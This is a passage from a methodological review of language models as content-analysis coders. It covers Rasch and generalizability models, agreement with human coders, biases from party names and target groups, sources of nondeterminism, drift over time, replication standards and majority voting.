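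### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model puts texts, items and coders on one scale. In the notation of Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

P_k is the probability of code k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the code just below it. The right side contains the text's level on the concept (θ), the item's difficulty (δ), the coder's severity (α) and the threshold for moving up to code k (τ_k). A more severe coder needs a more distrustful text to give the higher code. If the model holds, one number describes how two coders differ on every text and item.

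The change of coder in the distrust example comes close to this. The odds of a yes rise from 4 to 9 for distrustful articles, a factor of 2.25, and by a factor of 2.11 for the others. On the equation's logarithmic scale, these are shifts of 0.81 and 0.75, so the new coder is about 0.8 units less severe for both groups.

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to hate speech, in what may be the closest thing to an invariance test of language models as coders. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, ranging from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. They kept the comment and item values estimated from the human ratings and estimated how severe nine language models were on the same scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person did.

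The researchers then let severity vary from item to item. If the scale worked the same way for models and people, the adjustments for each item would be close to zero, but 30 of the 90 were statistically significant. Chance would produce only about nine, even at 10%, the loosest significance level the researchers mark. Relative to their overall severity, the models were more willing to apply the general label "hate speech" and mostly more reluctant on the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Adjustments for the group a comment targeted were significant in 82 of 126 cases. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, while most had a higher one for comments about gay people. A yearly series coded by one of these models could therefore rise because more of the comments targeted Muslims, even if the comments were no more hateful on average.

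Agreement statistics did not capture some of this. The models' codes had an alpha of 0.758 on the violence item, but the thresholds were out of order, so some response options were not the most likely choice at any level of violence. Severity also rose with general capability across a wider set of 33 models (a correlation of 0.52), so a project that kept moving to more capable models might record a decline in hate speech that had not happened.

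Rasch models also need a fixed point, because scales estimated separately each have their own zero. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates separate scales for human and model raters of summaries. To compare a scale built only from the models' codes with the human one, Sachdeva and Boudol assumed that the sentiment item was equally difficult on both. Linking the scales through another item would have moved every human item by the same amount and changed which items seemed to differ. Sunkavalli set zero at the pooled human score. Setting it at the models' average instead left the 219-point spread between the models unchanged, but each model's distance from zero depends on that choice.

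The standard model also makes strong assumptions, including that all raters are equally consistent and that a rater's severity does not depend on the order of rating (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). A researcher who wants to detect drift must therefore enter each language model version, or each month of coding, as a separate coder. Because a language model's scores for the same essay depended heavily on one another, the Rasch model described Sunkavalli's data only roughly, and Sunkavalli checked each conclusion about severity against simple averages. Large gaps in severity are not inevitable. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper on English language arts, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

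Few published studies test language models as coders for invariance, and most work on invariance studies the models in other roles. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests them as simulated survey respondents, and *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation, tests them as test-takers under 6,005 variations of the prompt. Sachdeva and Boudol compare models with one another and with people, but not across dates. Sunkavalli compares successive versions, but on essay scores. Researchers often skip invariance tests in longitudinal studies of people too. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed 186 psychological studies with repeated measurements and found that only 214 of the 597 variables that needed evidence of invariance had any. Fewer than a fifth had evidence at the scalar level.

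### How much does averaging over runs help?

Generalizability theory divides the variance in a set of scores among its sources. If several models each score every text several times,

total variance = texts + coders + texts × coders + runs.

The coder part comes from differences in severity. The texts × coders part arises when models rank the texts differently, and the run part is the variation when the same model scores the same text again. If a researcher uses one model and averages k runs, only the run part shrinks:

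error variance = coders + texts × coders + runs / k.

In Sunkavalli's essay data, differences in severity between coders accounted for 16.7% of the total variance, the interaction between texts and coders for 14.3%, and variation between runs for 7.8%. Even an unlimited number of runs would therefore remove only about a fifth of the error. One or two runs were enough to make each model's scores highly repeatable, and further runs made the scores more precise without reducing their bias.

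Kishore's simulated data show the same thing for a researcher who can also vary the prompt. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, but the generalizability coefficient for a single run was 0.74. This coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between texts, when only their ranking matters. Five runs raised it to 0.78, and no number of runs could have raised it above 0.80. One run from each of three models gave 0.87.

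When the level of the scores matters, as it does for a trend that continues across a change of coder, differences in severity also count as errors. The reliability figure that includes them, called dependability, was 0.67 for a single run. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's real data, differences between texts accounted for only 34% of the variance, stable differences between models for 33% and the remainder for 32%. When the scores of all seven models were averaged, rankings met the usual standard of 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, but levels met it on only five. These models came from seven companies, and successive versions from one company may differ less.

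Researchers can also limit their claims to a particular set of models, treating that set as the instrument. Differences between the models then no longer count as errors, which raises the coefficient for three models and four prompts from 0.93 to 0.98 in Kishore's simulation. For a series, the narrower claim holds only while all three models remain available and unchanged.

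## How well do language models agree with human coders?

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was the first widely cited comparison. The researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how platforms moderate content. The model judged whether texts were relevant and, for some of them, what topic they covered and how they framed the issue. A code counted as correct if it matched a label that two trained research assistants agreed on. By that standard, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than crowd workers (people paid per task through an online marketplace), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

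They also reported higher intercoder agreement for ChatGPT (91% at temperature 1 and 97% at 0.2) than for the research assistants (79%) or the crowd workers (56%). But the ChatGPT figures measure agreement between two runs of the same model, which Krippendorff calls stability, while the human figures measure agreement between different people, which he calls reproducibility. The comparison therefore does not show that ChatGPT was the more reliable coder.

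Later studies found that performance depended heavily on the task. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, asked several models whether tweets from American news outlets were political and whether they mentioned a person to illustrate the story. Research assistants agreed with each other about equally well on both questions (alpha 0.86 and 0.84). GPT-4 did well on the first, but on the second, with a generic prompt and no examples, it found only about a tenth of the tweets that people had coded yes. Human agreement on a task therefore did not reliably predict how well the model would do. A small classifier trained on human codes matched or beat every language model on both questions. The language models tested are now several generations old.

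### Fourteen studies recoded by people and models

The replication by Nakamura and colleagues is a much better guide to the position in 2026. For each of 14 published political science studies, they picked one yes/no concept and drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen models coded them, the newest being GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The three human coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students with training in political science, who worked from the same codebooks without discussing difficult cases. They agreed with one another to very different degrees:

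| Concept | Alpha among the three people | Average agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98.7% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93.3% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88.0% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86.0% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 84.7% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87.3% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72.0% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 88.7% |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85.3% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90.0% |
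| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75.3% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64.0% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53.3% |

Some alphas are low because the category being coded is rare. The coders agreed on 88% to 89% of texts for both fiscal policy and Western dysfunction, but alpha is only about half as high for Western dysfunction because few texts showed it.

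In the seven studies where human coders agreed best, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the individual coders. In the other seven studies, the human coders averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models agree with humans about as well as humans agree among themselves, which they call observational equivalence.

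The human benchmark is low, though. Nobody trained the three coders on these codebooks, and training can matter a great deal. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite a codebook for deciding whether politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have done better than the three coders. Their checks against outside coders offer limited reassurance. In three studies with usable original codes, the three coders disagreed with the original coders no more than they disagreed among themselves. Nakamura and colleagues also took detailed codebooks from three further projects. On one, which sorts manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy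 or neither, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the six original coders at about 0.44, and those coders agreed with one another at 0.45.

Crowd workers agreed with the human coders less than the models did, on average. Nakamura and colleagues assigned 165 crowd workers 20 texts each, half chosen because the models agreed on them and half because the models were most divided. Across the 14 studies, the crowd's alpha with the three human coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. The models agreed more with the human coders than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 studies.

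### The same texts divide people and models

To find out where the disagreements fell, the researchers set one human coder aside and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and about 66% of the others. In the lower-agreement studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

The models also disagreed with one another more on these texts. Gini impurity, roughly the chance that two models picked at random give a text different codes, was 0.075 where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they split (0.085 and 0.239 in the lower-agreement studies). Specialists also agreed less on the texts that were harder for the models. Five political scientists with expertise in two of the topics coded 20 texts from their own topic. Pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on the texts that were easy for the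 models and 60% on the others, though these percentages are rough because there were so few texts.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of six optional prompt parts on seven open-weight models. For every model except Mistral 7B, the codes varied more across prompts on texts the human coders had disagreed on. Explicit classification rules helped most, but they raised agreement with the human coders by only about three percentage points. Including a description of the original study made almost no difference.

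Rewriting a poor codebook raised agreement much more. The researchers took the category "adversary's domestic politics", from a study of the advice that American presidents received during Cold War crises, and added clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The human coders may have agreed more partly because they wrote the revision and had coded these texts before. That cannot explain the gain among crowd workers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to the old or new version. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old version and 0.36 with the new one, though only 22 workers took part in this comparison.

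### ContentBench and its jury

Some published agreement rates are far higher. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a public test of cheap models on content analysis. Its first data set contains 1,000 short posts about academic papers, which models must classify as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions or descriptions of procedure. The best ten of 59 models matched the reference code on 97.2% to 99.8% of the posts, and most of those ten could code 50,000 posts for under three dollars.

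The median model scored only 66.5%, and almost all the difference came from sarcasm. For example, one post enthusiastically praises a classroom trial whose benefit was 0.8 points on a 100-point test, and only 11 of the 59 models labelled it as criticism. Half of the data set consists of sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, labelled only 4% of these posts correctly, compared with 76% of the other half, which was balanced.

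How informative the top scores are depends on how Haman produced the reference codes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then coded them independently, and Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same code. Haman checked all 1,000 codes alone and could see the models' answer, so no human coded the posts independently. Haman acknowledges that requiring unanimity also removes the borderline texts on which coders usually differ. The rule removed only 18 of the 518 candidates for the balanced half, which suggests that posts written to fit a category are clearer than most real ones.

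Six of the top ten models come from Google and one from OpenAI, the two companies whose models wrote the posts. Similarities in how a company's models write and read could have helped them, although models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta also scored above 98%. The results are good evidence that cheap models can now recognise clear cases, including sarcasm, but they provide little evidence of how the same models would code ordinary news articles for distrust of the government.

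### Does the model apply the codebook or its own idea of the category?

A model can agree with human codes without following the codebook, because it has already learned a meaning for common words such as "protest". Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested this with codebooks for American protests, political violence in Pakistan, and party manifestos. They screened four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and scored two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on F1, which combines the share of a model's positive codes that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The best scores were 0.65 for protests, 0.57 for violence and 0.21 for the manifestos, whose codebook has 142 categories.

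Some of their tests changed the codebook. One swapped the names of the categories but not the definitions. A coder who follows the definitions should be able to handle this, but the models' accuracy fell. Another added a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the documents. The models had to answer correctly in all four combinations, with and without the rule and the sentence, and they did poorly. Mistral 7B also coded a manifesto sentence in favour of education funding as welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. Training on thousands of human-coded examples raised the best score on the violence data to 0.82.

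Newer and larger models do much better on the same material. When Nakamura and colleagues used the codebook for violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original codes at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three human coders. But a model could reach these scores partly by relying on the category names, and agreement alone cannot rule that out. Tai and Li review work from 2026 which found that a model's prior conception of a category still limits how far a written definition can change how it applies that category. If a model's coding depends partly on what it already associates with "protest", a successor with different associations will apply the same codebook differently, so a project that keeps its codebook fixed for ten years may still end up measuring something different.

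Models' associations with party names can change how they code a statement. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models code 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. The models coded each statement five times, once without a party name and once with each of four party names inserted. Adding the name of the Greens made a positive code 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party made a negative code 17.2 points more likely.

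Human coders in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's original 2018 experiment responded to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to those of the two centrist parties, while the models responded to all four. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party cues affect models more than people. That comparison is less certain than the main finding, because the estimated effect of the Greens' name on the models is 13.9 points in one statistical specification and 45.6 in another, and the estimate for human coders is 22.

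As with the hate-speech comments about Muslims, the bias can distort a trend when the mix of texts changes, for example if a newspaper quotes the Freedom Party more often each year. An overall agreement figure can also hide the bias. ChatGPT-4o's alpha with the human coders was 0.68 for statements with the centre-left party's name and 0.37 for statements with the Freedom Party's name.

### Model error or ambiguity?

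Nakamura and colleagues object to the usual practice of counting it as the model's mistake when its code differs from the human one. They argue that if models agree with people as well as people agree with each other, if both have trouble with the same texts, and if clearer rules help both, then many disagreements come from the text or the codebook, and the human code should not automatically be preferred. They suggest using disagreement between models to find the texts that people should review. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol looked for gaps in a codebook where models had disagreed, and experts then answered questions about how to fill them.

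Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, assume instead that every text has a correct code once the codebook is complete. Errors then come from either an incomplete definition or a failure to apply it. They compare four real codebooks for protest. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another sets no minimum and includes violence. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows is therefore correctly coded as a protest under some of these codebooks but not others. When a definition leaves a case open, human coders tend to ask about it, which forces the researcher to decide, whereas a model returns a plausible code. In their simulations, neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction based on expert codes removed the bias from an incomplete definition, because the experts were following the same definition.

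Both camps blame vague codebooks for much of the disagreement, and Halterman and Keith explicitly set aside tasks that are truly ambiguous. The camps disagree about texts that still divide careful coders after the rules have been improved as far as possible. Nakamura and colleagues say that some of these texts have no single correct code.

Texts that both people and models find hard to code are not necessarily ambiguous. One sentence in a long speech may settle the code and still be easy to miss. Nakamura and colleagues examined six features of texts, including negation and rare words, and only length significantly predicted disagreement among the human coders. Oversight explains this at least as well as ambiguity does. People and models can also agree because they share a bias. Both coded statements more negatively when they were attributed to the Freedom Party than when no party was named,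 and this shared bias would improve the models' score on a test of agreement.

It is probably more useful to settle disagreements between the model and human coders category by category. Tai and Li propose that a reviewer read five to ten of the disputed texts for each recurring error and check them against the written rules. If the rules clearly support the human code, the model was wrong. If they support the model's code, the human code is suspect. If the rules are unclear but the existing definition contains the answer, the researcher should rewrite the rules. If only a new criterion would settle the case, the question is substantive and rewording will not help. Tai and Li tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on the Pakistan and European summit codebooks, and targeted rewrites reduced errors on held-out texts. When they repeated the analysis with a Gemma model, some of the problem categories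 and improvements carried over, but others were specific to one model. A codebook refined for one model may therefore need more work when researchers replace that model, and any change to the rules could itself break the series.

### Why agreement at one date says little about a series

Most of these figures pool texts from many years. The gun-control texts, for example, include editorials from 1930 to 2008 in the National Rifle Association's magazine. A random sample of 100 texts from such a collection has too few from any one decade to show whether agreement rose or fell.

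Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT code the relevance of tweets from two periods with the same codebook. Its codes were 70% accurate on tweets about content moderation from January 2020 to April 2021 and 59% accurate on tweets from January 2023. The researchers traced the drop to tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the model often misclassified. The prompt gave no examples of such tweets. Anyone who validated the model only on the first set would have overstated its accuracy on the second by 11 points.

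A good score for one model also does not carry over to its successor. In ContentBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini recognised 26% of the hard sarcastic posts, while the company's two cheap GPT-5 models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, recognised 99% and 5% respectively. Haman selected those posts for their difficulty, so ordinary posts would show smaller differences between models. Still, a project that upgraded in 2025 could have measured a sharp rise in sarcasm or a fall to almost none, depending on which of the two it chose.

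The old and new coders in the distrust example agreed with the truth about equally well but reported shares six points apart. The gap can be much larger when agreement is lower. Suppose that human coders find distrust in 30% of articles and a model's alpha with them is 0.60, close to the average alpha among people in the better half of Nakamura and colleagues' studies. The model will report 49% if all its errors are false alarms and 16% if they are all misses. Real models make both kinds of error, so the gap would usually be smaller.

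Even if the ambiguity argument is right, ambiguous texts can still shift the reported share from year to year. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating a share twice, once with every ambiguous text coded no and once with every one coded yes, and reporting the range. Their three human coders disagreed on 19% of texts in the higher-agreement studies and 37% in the others. If 19% of articles are ambiguous in each of two years and nothing else changes, the reported share could rise or fall by up to 19 points even if every code is defensible.

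That worst case arises only if the coder resolves all the ambiguous articles one way in the first year and the other way in the second. If it applies the same rule each time, the trend is much less likely to be distorted, whichever defensible reading the rule favours. Models differ greatly in how consistently they code ambiguous texts. When Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its code at least once on 41% of the texts on which the human coders had disagreed, while Gemma 3 27B did so on only 2%.

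## Does the same model give the same codes when it is run again?

The same model gives most texts the same codes when it is run again. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 code texts for 14 yes/no tasks from published social science, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. About 85% of the codes were the same all three times, and these were about 19% more accurate than the rest. So the texts whose codes change between runs are mostly the difficult ones, as in the repeated runs by Nakamura and colleagues.

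The model's tendencies must also stay stable over the course of a series. Suppose a model codes an ambiguous article "yes" in 70% of runs. The code from any one run can't be known in advance, but this does little harm to a trend if the rate is still 70% a year later. A shift to 50% for this article and many like it would distort the trend.

### Why do identical requests produce different codes?

*Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four causes of variation in a model's output: deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, expert routing and silent updates. Setting the temperature to zero removes only deliberate sampling.

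Sampling is the random choice of the next piece of text. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to one. At temperature 0.2, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 0.99. The code is much more repeatable, but if the right answer is "no", the model is wrong about 99% of the time instead of 70%.

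Researchers can no longer count on being able to set the temperature to 0. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested commercial models on 70 prompts built from public documents on blood glucose meters, sending each prompt five times on each of two consecutive days. The models had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine", a task close to coding. Eight of the model deployments rejected a temperature of 0 and ran at their default settings. Four from Google accepted the value but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at 0, without reasoning before its answer, and still changed some of its labels between runs.

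Rounding explains how that can happen. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same batch would give the same result every time, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a researcher can't control.

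These differences are tiny and matter only when two possible next words are almost tied, which happens sooner or later in a long answer. When Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0, it got 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens (pieces of text). A coder that answers with one word has much less chance to diverge than one that writes a page of reasoning first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds the problem most pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of argument and a different answer. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the leftover randomness as an effective temperature, which depends on the system that runs the model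 and is above zero even when the temperature is set to zero.

Some models are made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and pass each piece of text through only a few of them. This selection is called expert routing, and choosing different experts can change the output.

Providers can also change how they run a model without telling users. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, list changes a provider might make when its servers are busy, such as shortening the prompt or sending requests to a compressed copy of the model. Some model names also refer to whatever version is current. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates the models whose names end in "latest".

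An open-weight model can give different verdicts depending on which service runs it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on two services, with the same prompts and always taking the most likely next word. The verdicts matched on 217 of 279 cases (78%). On 147 cases with conflicting evidence, the model made the error under study, choosing a side anyway, 48% of the time on one service and 39% on the other. The task was to judge evidence, but it also required picking one label from a short list, so coded categories could shift in the same way. Results from one model on two services do not show how large such differences usually are.

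Researchers who run a model on their own machines can remove the rounding differences by using software whose results do not depend on batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that its version slows a model by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's method. Also fixing the seed (the number that starts the random choices) makes even higher-temperature output repeatable. Coqueret and colleagues add that exact repetition still depends on keeping all the hardware and software the same.

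### What happened when researchers repeated the coding?

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, tested consistency "over time" on only three consecutive evenings in August 2024. Seven models, one of them with two prompts, rated 100 short texts from 1 to 5, with 25 texts for each of four qualities. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the texts. A value of 1 means a model's ratings did not change.

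| Quality | Alpha among 33 people | Consistency of each model over three evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.990 to 1.000 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.965 to 0.997 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.966 to 0.996 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.299 to 0.837 |

The last column leaves out Gemini's scores for political leaning (−0.412) and sarcasm (−0.065), which indicate no consistency. The human coders rated each text only once, so the human column measures reproducibility rather than stability.

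Most of the texts were easy, such as a customer declaring hatred for a product, which probably helps explain the near-perfect figures. Sarcasm was harder, and GPT-4o scored 0.697 on it with the ordinary prompt but only 0.394 when the prompt told it to play two graders and a judge who made the final decision. The role play made almost no difference on the other three qualities. This is weak evidence because there were only 25 texts, but it suggests that an agent coder with more steps may be less repeatable on difficult categories.

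Numerical answers can be equally steady over short periods. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between survey responses rather than between repeated calls. The test does not show how the model would have answered six months later.

Pangakis and Wolken ran GPT-4 on their 14 coding tasks in April 2023 and again in November. Average accuracy rose by 0.007 and average F1 by 0.022, and they concluded that performance had not changed much. This is reassuring about quality, but a series could still break even when the averages change this little, as with the old and new coders in the distrust example.

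#### A physics question, every three hours

Tschisgale and Wulff collected the densest series. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent one physics question to a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o, ten times every three hours, at temperature 1. The model had to decide which of four statements were correct and earned a quarter of a point for each right decision. Over 6,930 answers it averaged 0.632, with no significant upward or downward trend. With so many answers, a lasting change of 0.02 or 0.03 would probably have been visible.

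Tschisgale and Wulff also looked for regular rhythms by averaging the ten answers at each time point and applying Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into waves of different lengths. Six waves, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days, passed their significance test. Together these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the averages and moved the expected score by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that daily and weekly changes in server load cause the rhythms, but they did not test this.

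The paper's own figures give two reasons to doubt these rhythms. The test allowed a 5% chance of a false positive at each of almost 90 frequencies, so pure noise would produce about four significant waves. Noise also explains nearly all the variation. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26² / 10 = 0.0068 even if the model had never changed. The reported strength of the waves implies the actual variance was about 0.0069, so a real rhythm could hardly make up a fifth of it.

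For researchers who code texts, the lack of a trend is the more solid result, although it comes from one snapshot and one question. If the rhythms are real, they would mainly affect texts the model is undecided about. They would distort a series if, for example, researchers coded one month's articles on Monday morning and the next month's on Saturday night. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading runs evenly over a full week. Coding the articles from all months in random order would also help.

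#### A jump under an unchanged name

The longest series comes from materials science. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) used fixed prompts over 18 months to ask OpenAI's models for many compounds' bandgaps, which determine how well the compounds conduct electricity. At each date they ran every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.1 and kept the most common answer.

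| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT model trained further on this task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues trace GPT-4o's 43% to 20 November 2024, when the endpoint (the address to which users send requests) changed. Their prompts had not changed, but the error rose sharply within a day, most likely because requests were now going to a different version of the model.

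These percentages do not show how many codes would have changed, because a small shift in a model's behaviour changes any number it produces but changes a category only for texts near the category's boundary. The finding that a model can change abruptly while keeping the same name does apply to coding. A researcher who retested the model once a year would have seen the difference without knowing when it began.

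### How consistent are people?

Human coders also change as they work. They may become stricter or more lenient, or gradually settle on a different reading of a rule. Testing specialists call this rater drift. *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Congdon and McQueen, 2000) followed 16 trained raters who scored the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. Ten of the raters were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Tschisgale and Wulff note that people's attention and consistency also vary with fatigue, the time of day and the day of the week. They see one advantage for people, who can sometimes notice that they are tired and make up for it.

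A human coder's consistency is hard to measure because a coder who sees the same article again a week later may remember the first code. A model that codes each text in a separate call has no memory of its earlier codes, so researchers can repeat its coding as often as they like.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a 2024 study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated labelling tasks over several months with crowd workers, hosted models and a Llama model on their own machines. The hosted models' codes varied more from round to round than the crowd workers' codes, while the local Llama model's codes varied less. This suggests that much of the instability came from how companies run and update their models.

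Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison was asymmetric because it compared variation across several models with variation within a single pool of crowd workers, and a single pool will naturally look more stable. They would compare several models with several pools, for example by hiring three new research assistants every month. Nobody knows whether people would still look more stable than models in such a test.

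The objection is fair if the question is whether people in general are more consistent than models in general. It matters less to a project that codes one series with one hosted model and needs to know how much that model varies over time. The crowd may also have had another advantage, because projects usually combine several workers' answers into one code, which smooths out individual differences. A closer comparison would combine the answers of several runs or models.

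### What would count as a successful replication?

Researchers who store every code can reproduce a published trend exactly, even when the model would not give the same codes again. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, rerunning the analysis on the stored outputs gives the same numbers, but asking the same dated model snapshots for new outputs produces a new sample, "not a replication". To test whether a model still codes as it did, researchers have to run it on the texts again.

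For this second kind of check, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a probabilistic standard. The original researchers run the coding several times and report the average and spread of the results. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average F1. Similar margins apply to the spread, the number of texts that change code and any regression coefficients estimated from the codes. The original researchers must also report the exact model version, prompt, settings, software and date of access.

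When a coder's results vary between runs, it is sensible to accept a replication that falls within two standard deviations of the original runs, but this margin is strictest for the most stable models. In one test, on political advertising, the open-weight model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs. Two standard deviations come to about 0.002, so a replication with an F1 of 0.509 would fail over a trivial difference. A model whose scores varied by 0.05 would have a much wider margin and would pass far more easily.

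Setting a fixed margin for each year's share, as in an equivalence test, would avoid this problem because the margin does not depend on how much the runs vary.

### What does majority voting fix?

Many researchers code each text several times and keep the most frequent code. If a model gives the right code in 80% of runs, a majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If it gives the right code in 20% of runs, the majority will be right 6% of the time. Voting makes the codes more repeatable in both cases, but it improves accuracy only on texts where the model already gives the right code more often than any other.

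Voting can also change the reported share. Imagine 1,000 articles, of which the model always codes 150 yes and 700 no. The other 150 are borderline, and the model codes each of them yes with a probability of 0.6. Later, after a change that nobody announced, the probability drops to 0.4. The expected shares coded yes are:

| Rule for combining runs | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
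| One run | 24.0% | 21.0% |
| Majority of 5 runs | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Majority of 25 runs | 27.7% | 17.3% |

With a single run, chance moves the first figure by only about 0.6 points either way, less than half the uncertainty from sampling 1,000 articles. Run-to-run variation is therefore a much bigger problem for the code of an individual text than for a yearly share. Voting over 25 runs makes each code more repeatable, but it enlarges a spurious fall from three points to more than ten, because it amplifies the change from a slight lean towards yes to a slight lean towards no. This is an extreme case, and voting would not enlarge the shift if the borderline articles had probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.

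Switching from one run to a vote partway through a series would itself cause a jump in the share, here from 24.0% to 27.7%, so the rule for combining runs has to stay the same, like the rest of the coding protocol. Researchers who mainly want the share can average the runs instead, counting an article that the model codes yes in 15 of 25 runs as 0.6 of a yes. The expected share then stays at 24.0% before the change and 21.0% after it, with less random variation than a single run.

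Averaging does not remove the three-point fall, though. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that combining runs assumes they come from the same distribution. Twenty-five runs on one day show precisely how the model codes that day. If it coded last year's articles differently, more runs today will not correct last year's codes.

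## How much do the codes depend on the prompt and the agent's set-up?

A project can use the same frozen model for ten years and its coding can still change, because the codes also depend on everything else the model reads along with the text. Researchers may add a rule about quotations, tidy up a sentence in the instructions, or put 25 articles into each request to save money. Adding a rule clearly changes the codebook. Several studies have measured whether the other two changes, which seem harmless, also affect the codes.

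### The prompt stability score

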